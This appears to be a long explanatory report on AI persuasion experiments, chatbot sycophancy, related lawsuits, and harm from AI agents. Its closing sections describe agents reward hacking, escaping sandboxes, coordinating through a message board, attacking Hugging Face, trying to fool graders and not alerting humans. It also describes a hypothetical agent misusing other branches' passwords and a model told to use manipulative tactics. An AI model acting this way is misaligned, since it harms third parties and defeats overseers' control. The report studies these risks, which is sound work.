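Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

People in the first group chatted with a model that had a covert goal, such as persuading them to support police use of live facial recognition, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. The second group's model had the covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The control group read information cards that favoured one side and did not use AI.

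Afterwards the participants gave their opinion again. The researchers counted how many had changed sides, and how many of those who already leaned the model's way had moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale. They then tested whether people would act on their views:

- In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and give up part of a bonus to a campaign group.
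- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask for a financial adviser and stake an extra bonus on their choice.
- In health, they chose between two supplements, and could ask for a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers debriefed everyone at the end.

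The paper gives its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance therefore means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.5, and the way back to a probability is:

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

That gives 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 33%. So an odds ratio of 2 takes a 20% chance to 33%, and not to 40%.

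The percentages in the table below come from the participant counts in the paper's appendix, and the odds ratios compare each AI group with the group that read cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio, covert goal only | Odds ratio, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 | 2.10 |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25 | 1.34 |
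| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 | 4.76 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 | 3.44 |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 | 1.42 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 | 1.16 |

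The largest effects were in finance. The share of people whose view grew stronger nearly tripled, from 17% to 49%. The odds ratio is higher, at 4.76, because it compares odds rather than shares. In policy, the model clearly changed opinions and increased signatures, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance.

The health results were weak. When the model had only a covert goal, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. When it was instructed to manipulate people, it got more of them to switch supplements but had no clear effect on whether they paid for a trial or asked for advice. These results don't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health, because participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training on medical topics made it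 stick rigidly to the information in its instructions. The cards were also unusually persuasive on this subject, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users.

Results from Britain and America didn't carry over to India. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In health and policy, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to sign, ask for advice or pay. Because these comparisons pool all the groups, including the people who read cards, they can't show whether the AI had more influence in India or whether Indian participants were more willing to act with or without it.

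A more basic gap is that no participant talked to an AI that argued honestly and openly for one side. Both AI groups talked to an AI with a hidden goal, and the control group had cards, with no way to ask questions. Some of the difference between the AI groups and the control group must come from conversation itself, but the experiments don't show how much. That is presumably why the paper calls its measure of success "persuasive efficacy" and avoids the word "manipulative."

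### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

The paper measures both efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or actions as a result of manipulation, and propensity, which is how often a model tries to manipulate. To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false urgency, and turning people against an out-group. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of the responses when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini had the covert goal but no instruction to manipulate.

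These rates are rough. The model that did the counting agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but it matched human labels on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. People themselves disagree about whether some statements are fair warnings or appeals to fear.

How often the model used manipulative tactics was not a reliable guide to how effective it was. In policy, it used them three times as often with the instructions, but the share of people who changed sides was 49% with the instructions and 46% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The instructions did make the model more effective on some measures in finance and health, but the researchers hadn't counted tactics there.

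Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to side with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct them for the number of comparisons they made. The model may also have appealed to fear or guilt because someone was already resisting. A developer who trained a model to avoid the eight tactics would reduce the harm to the process, but might barely change the model's influence over people.

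### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with people who are good at persuasion, a harder test than beating a set of cards. Most of the researchers are from Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

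Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points more than the unrelated chat did. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people by 7.2. The most persuasive people were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with about 12.9 for the AI models.

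Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. This brought them to 9.7 points, about 4 fewer than the AI. A debater typically wrote 54 words in a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 in less than a second. The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

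That tie is relevant to covert use. An operator who openly offers a chatbot can let it write at full speed, but one who wants it to pass for a human stranger can't have it send 300 words instantly. This limit would remove much of the model's advantage over experts, though it would still match a trained debate champion in every conversation.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 human canvassers came from a British fundraising firm that had worked for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised donations by about 7p per person and the AI raised them by about 21p. This shows that the effect extends beyond answers on a questionnaire, although persuading someone to give 21p is much less serious than taking their savings.

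### What makes the models persuasive

The evidence so far suggests that a model's persuasiveness depends more on how many factual claims it makes than on knowing each person's weaknesses. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. They told the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points.

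Personalisation added only 0.43 points, even though some models had the person's age, politics and own explanation of their views. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But according to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, most scholars accept that such targeting works, and Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles did better than untailored ones. These findings may conflict partly because they count different things as personalised. Any chatbot responds to what a person has just told it, so a profile may add little to a conversation and more to an advertisement.

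Giving someone many facts is rational persuasion only if the facts are true and the listener has time to weigh them. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the claims made by one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to focus on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would produce 22 checkable claims in a conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

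The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. A model may make false claims because it needs many supporting claims and runs out of good ones. Whatever the cause, people rarely notice. In the debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of false claims and whether participants felt the other side had made things up.

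*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in real election campaigns. The researchers randomly assigned people in the US, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that favoured one of the two leading candidates. The conversations typically affected voters' preferences more than video advertisements do. According to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), talking for about six minutes to a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary by two political scientists on both 2025 studies, notes that the chatbots' claims were not always accurate, especially when the chatbots supported right-wing positions. The two also worry, as quoted in Nature Asia (2025), that this happened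 even when the models were explicitly told to be truthful.

The listener cannot see everything that determines whether such a conversation counts as manipulation. If the model or its operator knows that the claims are false, it is deception. If the model tries to be accurate but gets a third of its facts wrong, nobody intends to bypass the listener's judgement, but that judgement still fails. Even true claims may bypass it if they arrive too fast for anyone to think of a reply.

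### Changing minds and getting people to act

Political campaigns often care about people's opinions only as a means of getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked British adults to sign real petitions under their own names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in a second.

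Supplying information about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy, but it raised signatures the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the techniques, including emotional appeals and helping people plan when and how to act, raised signatures by 23.7 points.

The effect on opinions came mainly from people who hadn't supported the cause, while the effect on signatures came mainly from people who already did. A manipulator may therefore not need to turn opponents into supporters, which is hard, if they can get enough sympathisers to turn up, donate or harass someone. A test that only measures opinions, as most published ones do, could miss a large part of the danger.

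### From paid volunteers to the public

Sceptics accept most of these results but doubt that they apply to ordinary life. The participants had volunteered for paid studies, and the median conversation with the debaters and their AI rivals lasted 14 minutes. Very few people would give a stranger's political message that long. Nature Asia notes that people in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it isn't clear whether a real campaign would have the same effect. King gives a similar caution about Google DeepMind's results. Ben Tappin, a co-author of all three Hackenburg studies, has argued that in digital mass persuasion the number of people who see a message matters more than how persuasive it is.

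In the 2025 experiments, people could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they stayed for seven on average, so payment explains only part of their attention. But they had already agreed to take part, and getting people to agree is the hardest step in a campaign. A covert operator also needs accounts and phone numbers to reach people, and platforms try to shut out fake accounts.

The effects also fade. A month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the initial change remained. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered again, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4, so the AI's influence did not fade faster than theirs. The effect on charitable giving had disappeared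 about four and a half months later, when participants received a new £1.

If both sides in an election use equally persuasive models, their efforts may partly cancel out. Power could then pass to the companies that supply the models and decide which positions they will argue for. People can also learn to distrust a model. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions. It persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. Distrust is a crude defence, however, since in this case it made people less likely to correct their mistakes. Research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that labelling a message as AI-generated does not, alone, make it less persuasive.

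The main reply to the sceptics is that a small effect can matter when it is cheap to repeat. Suppose an operation contacts 10 million voters, 1% of them stay for a proper conversation, and 2% of those vote differently as a result. Those 2,000 votes would change very few national elections but could decide a close local one. At the £12 an hour that the debating study paid its ordinary persuaders, 100,000 conversations of 14 minutes would cost £280,000 in wages. If a model could hold each one for 5p, they would cost £5,000. These figures are invented, apart from the wage and the 14 minutes, but a cost difference that large would let a small group attempt what once required a party or a state.

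Such a group wouldn't necessarily need a leading company's model, either. Safeguards on commercial services don't apply to an open model that someone runs at home. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a small open model that can run on a laptop, and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o released the previous summer.

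Hackenburg and colleagues report that political campaigns and covert influence operations are now said to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters and other members of the public. Their sources include a National Public Radio story on campaign texts, a case study from a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and Anthropic's September 2026 report on the misuse of its models. These reports show that some groups are willing to use AI this way, but they are much weaker evidence that the operations work. To measure the effect, researchers would have to know whom the operators contacted and compare those people with similar people who weren't contacted. Covert operators don't publish lists of their contacts, and the effect of a single fake recording on Slovakia's election is still disputed.

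The sceptical case is strongest for national elections, where a manipulator needs to reach huge numbers of people and the effect has to last until polling day. It is much weaker for fraud, because a fraudster can ignore everyone who doesn't reply, and the victim has to believe him only until the money has gone. In the past he also needed staff to keep up the conversations, which limited how many people he could target at once.

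## How ordinary use can harm the user

A chatbot can seriously harm its user even when nobody intends harm or tries to manipulate anyone. This can happen when a lonely teenager looks for company or a patient asks whether she can take less of a drug. The model may be wrong, or it may be sycophantic, which means that it agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interest.

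### How training rewards agreement

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. It is a by-product of a stage of training in which the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many of the scores depend on human judgements, and people like to hear that they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people would prefer.

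Developers combine several signals, so a lot depends on how much weight each one gets. In this invented example, a user asks whether to quit his job and put his savings into a weak business idea:

| | Quality of the advice | User approval | Total, weighted 80/20 | Total, weighted 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

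Training on the same two answers favours the frank one if most of the weight is on quality, and the flattering one if most of it is on approval.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

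The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

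Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial had much the same weakness as the training. If people reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in any test that asks whether they liked it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company also added tests for sycophancy and said it would now hold back a release over behaviour problems, even when the user figures looked good.

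This account comes from the company that made the mistake, and it doesn't include a count of the people the update harmed. But it shows that a developer can make a widely used model noticeably more sycophantic without meaning to, and release it after several kinds of testing.

### What changes in a long conversation

A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. If a man writes that his neighbours are spying on him and the chatbot replies sympathetically, both messages shape its next reply. His next message may treat the spying as fact, and the chatbot is then likely to reply in a way that fits that belief. After a few hundred messages, the man and the chatbot may have built up a detailed story together.

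Safeguards can also weaken during long conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation got longer. A developer who tests mostly single questions can miss this. Warning signs may also be spread over many messages that each look harmless, a problem OpenAI described in 2026 as a difficult, long-term challenge.

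Even if the safeguards didn't weaken, long use would give them more chances to fail. If a model handled 1% of risky messages badly, and each failure were independent, someone who sent 5 such messages would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one bad reply, and someone who sent 200 would have about an 87% chance. Real failures are probably not independent, because a bad reply stays in the conversation and can make the next one more likely.

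Many users are partly protected by people around them, such as a friend who criticises a bad business plan or a sister who questions a mistaken suspicion about the neighbours. People who are isolated, depressed or losing touch with reality have less of this protection, and they may turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to. If the model is sycophantic, it confirms their thinking when they need someone to question it.

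Developers can reduce the problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. On a separate set of more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the version released that August. OpenAI wrote the guidelines and the tests, and used automated graders for these scores. Clinicians whom it asked to judge replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

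### Experiments on sycophancy

Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, and her colleagues have measured how common this behaviour is and how it affects people. Their paper *ELEPHANT* (2025) tested models on moral conflicts described from each side in turn. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared the answers of 11 leading models with those of people. The models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. If people approved of 40 out of 100 actions, for instance, the models would have approved of about 60.

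The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a sycophantic or a more critical reply. In the other, they chatted with a model about a real conflict from their own lives. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

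Because participants were randomly assigned to a version of the model, the difference in attitudes was an effect of the model. But the researchers measured people's stated intentions soon after the exchange, and being stubborn in a quarrel is far less serious than a psychiatric emergency. People's preference for the version that gave them worse advice may be more worrying, since it means that neither customers' choices nor their ratings will push a company to fix the problem.

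### Four weeks with a chatbot

Flattery is one reason people may come to depend on a chatbot. OpenAI uses the term "emotional reliance" for signs that someone is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked, which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

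Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text chatbots at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among people who used them heavily. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent. Among heavy users, even impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence, so a company can't prevent dependence just by keeping its chatbot off personal topics.

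The clearest pattern in the trial was that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so it is unclear whether heavier use caused these differences or lonely people simply talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks with ChatGPT was better or worse than four weeks without it.

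### Wrong advice

A model can also hurt someone by making a mistake. If it gives a user the wrong dose for a drug, the danger depends little on the user's state of mind.

A model with extensive medical knowledge may still be of little help to a patient. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some had help from one of three language models, while a control group used whatever sources they liked. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than the control group at either task. The models' answers sometimes confused users, and users left out important details, which they may still do with newer models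 that have more medical knowledge.

A lawsuit filed on 27 October 2026 concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* reports her parents' allegations. Wan asked ChatGPT about reducing her medication because she feared it was affecting her in job interviews. The chatbot first recommended medical supervision, but then allegedly drew up a plan to stop the drug in about 25 days. When she reported confusion and missing time, it allegedly said that her brain was adjusting. She died in February 2026, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

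The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT praised Wan for refusing a blood test and advised her to hide the changes before a medical appointment. She allegedly sent 10,761 messages in September 2025, about 359 a day. If the allegations are true, her heavy reliance on ChatGPT and its sycophancy kept her away from the doctors who could have corrected the factual error.

Nobody has proved the allegations, and the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death. People with epilepsy can die suddenly while taking their medication, although the low level of the drug in her blood fits her parents' account. OpenAI called the circumstances heartbreaking and said ChatGPT should not replace professional care. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports another suit, in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's health advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance,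 made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

### A million people a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed certain signs of distress in their conversations. The Decoder, a technology news site, multiplied the shares by about 800 million weekly users:

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
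|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the three figures gives nearly 3 million, but the actual number of people is lower because some users appear in more than one row. The number also rises with the number of users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. At the same rates, that would mean 1.35 million people with signs of suicidal planning, though nobody outside the company knows whether the rates stayed the same.

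OpenAI warns that rare signs of danger, such as suicide planning, are hard to count. For example, a million users might include 1,000 who are planning suicide. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 800 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The company would report a rate of 0.18% when the true rate is 0.1%. More than half of the people flagged would not be planning suicide, and the detector would miss 200 who were.

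Even a perfect detector wouldn't show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. In any group of 800 million people, many are suicidal or psychotic in a given week for reasons unrelated to software. Some of them tell a chatbot, and the estimates include them whether it helped, hurt or made no difference.

Estimating the harm also requires knowing what share of these people the chatbot left worse off than they would otherwise have been. To use invented rates, if it harmed 1 in 10,000 of the 1.2 million each week and kept 2 in 10,000 from harming themselves, it would harm 120 people a week and protect 240. The product could then do more good than harm overall, but that wouldn't settle whether the company should have prevented the 120 injuries.

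The estimates also leave out some users who are harmed. For example, a patient who calmly follows bad advice about her medication may not be counted in any row of the table, because she shows no sign of suicidal planning or psychosis.

### The court cases

Families have sued over individual cases. Megan Garcia filed the first prominent lawsuit, Garcia v. Character Technologies, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. He had been using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports Garcia's allegation that the app let her son form an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot that drew him away from his family, and that the app did not respond adequately when he talked about harming himself.

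One question in the case was whether an app that produces conversation is a product, since makers can be liable for a badly designed product. According to a legal briefing from George Mason University, the case supports the view that Character.AI may count as a product. No jury decided whether the app contributed to the boy's death. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle this suit and four others on undisclosed terms. Character.AI had announced the previous autumn that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company entered bankruptcy proceedings in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer.

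The best-known case against OpenAI is Raine v. OpenAI, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. His parents allege that it encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

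OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had been suicidal for years before he used it. It also says that he got around its warnings by saying he was writing about a fictional character. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes a filing in which the company attributes any harm at least partly to his misuse of the product.

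Both sides could be right about the messages, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still write something dangerous in between. The conversations may have made a difference even if the user had a long history of suicidal thoughts, but that history makes it harder to tell what would have happened without them.

In February 2026 a judge's order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped the Raines' case with eleven others. OpenAI supported the grouping, and the Raines opposed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the original request were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner, sycophancy and constant availability together encouraged a harmful dependence.

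*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more suits against the company, filed by state attorneys general on 14 October 2026. Florida had already sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. That may be easier to prove than that OpenAI caused a death, because a court can find that a company misled its customers without deciding what caused any one person's suicide.

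OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement, since first filings often leave out relevant facts. That is fair, because plaintiffs choose which messages to quote. But outsiders have few other ways to see long conversations that went wrong, so they have reason to study the lawsuits before any verdict.

### Evidence of benefit

Talking to a chatbot helps some people. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half could use Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among the users with depression, depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51%, significantly more than among those on the waiting list.

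The Therabot trial is better evidence than the study by Fang and colleagues on whether a chatbot can help, because it had a comparison group without one. But clinicians helped design Therabot, and staff watched for dangerous messages and could step in. The trial also compared it with a waiting list, not with a human therapist. It shows what a carefully supervised chatbot can do for people who know they are in treatment, while the lawsuits concern general products, such as ChatGPT, that people used alone for hours.

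The comparison with waiting is still relevant because many people who confide in a chatbot late at night have no therapist to call. A developer that made its model refuse to discuss suicide would prevent some dangerous replies but leave other people with nobody to talk to.

### What would show that a chatbot caused harm

The best test would randomly assign similar people to different versions of a chatbot and compare what happened to them. No ethics board would let researchers give suicidal people a version they expected to be harmful, but a company could introduce a new safeguard to users in random order. In February 2026 OpenAI was planning a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, who would receive a notification when the user may need support. If a randomly chosen half of users got the feature three months before the other half and had fewer emergencies than they did in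 that time, that would be good evidence that it worked.

Such a trial would need about 12 million people in each group, followed for a year, to have a good chance of detecting a 10% change in suicide deaths. This assumes that 14 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year, roughly the American rate. OpenAI has enough users for this, but it would need to learn who had died, which would mean linking private conversations to health records. A trial that measured hospital visits could be smaller, because they are more common than deaths.

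Abrupt changes to a product can serve as a rougher test of whether it harms users. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so researchers could compare how emergencies changed after that date among its heavy users and among users of other models. They would have to allow for the distress of losing a companion, which could increase emergencies in the weeks after the removal even if the model had been doing harm.

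Evidence about average effects would not settle a particular case. If a trial found that a sycophantic model raised the number of suicides by 10%, from 10 to 11, it would not show which of the 11 people would otherwise have lived. For a single death, a court has to look at whether the person's thinking changed after particular replies, whether they acted on specific advice, and what else was happening in their life. Conversation logs are unusually good evidence of the first two, but they contain much less about what the person heard from friends, family and doctors.

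## How an agent can cause harm that nobody asked for

An agent acts by itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does no damage until somebody follows it. An agent can send messages, spend money and log in to other people's systems, often taking hundreds of steps before anyone checks its work, so it can do harm that its user neither wanted nor knew about.

Suppose the makers of Shelfwise, the imaginary program that orders medicines for pharmacies, turn it into an agent. A pharmacist tells it to keep insulin in stock and gives it a web browser and access to the pharmacy chain's shared files. The wholesaler is rationing insulin to 20 packs per branch. The agent finds the passwords of six other branches in the shared files, logs in as each one, and orders their combined 120 packs for delivery to the pharmacist's branch. The pharmacist sees only a message that the order went through, and the other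 branches run out a week later.

The pharmacist meant no harm, and the agent did what she asked. The wholesaler had set a limit, but anyone with a few passwords could get around it. The pharmacist never thought to tell the agent not to use the other branches' accounts. A human assistant would probably have known not to, or would have asked.

### How training can reward a forbidden shortcut

Training by reward, which can teach a chatbot to flatter its users, can also teach an agent to cheat, a problem researchers call reward hacking. If an agent is graded only on whether a task succeeded, it gets the same reward for cheating as for doing the work.

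OpenAI gives two examples in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site. The site had no setting for the time, so the agent took control of the underlying computer and changed the time there. This kind of probing became more common during a training run for the model behind most of the break-in.

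Impossible tasks add to the problem because they leave no honest way to succeed. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, it tried and failed to get online by attacking the internal server that supplied its software. Four days later an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note on the same server, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some of them had used the server to reach the internet.

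### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its trouble began in July, when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified software weakness. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. It switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline.

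*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did. The records include the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and the investigators rely on this text when they say that an agent believed something.

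About 1,200 agents found one another through a new message board on the software server, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model. Most of the discussion on the board was about tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed there.

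Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the secret code that counted as proof of success. But they believed an automated grader would also check how they got it, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the grader, and some hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's private data. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the code alone would have earned a perfect score.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues think most were trying to learn how the grader worked. They had an AI system classify the main motive of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It classified about 60 as trying to learn about the grader and about 30 as looking for solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap.

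Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking, and concluded, "We should continue." A few held back, including one that called the activity malicious and refused to take part. In all the records, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and no agent actually alerted one.

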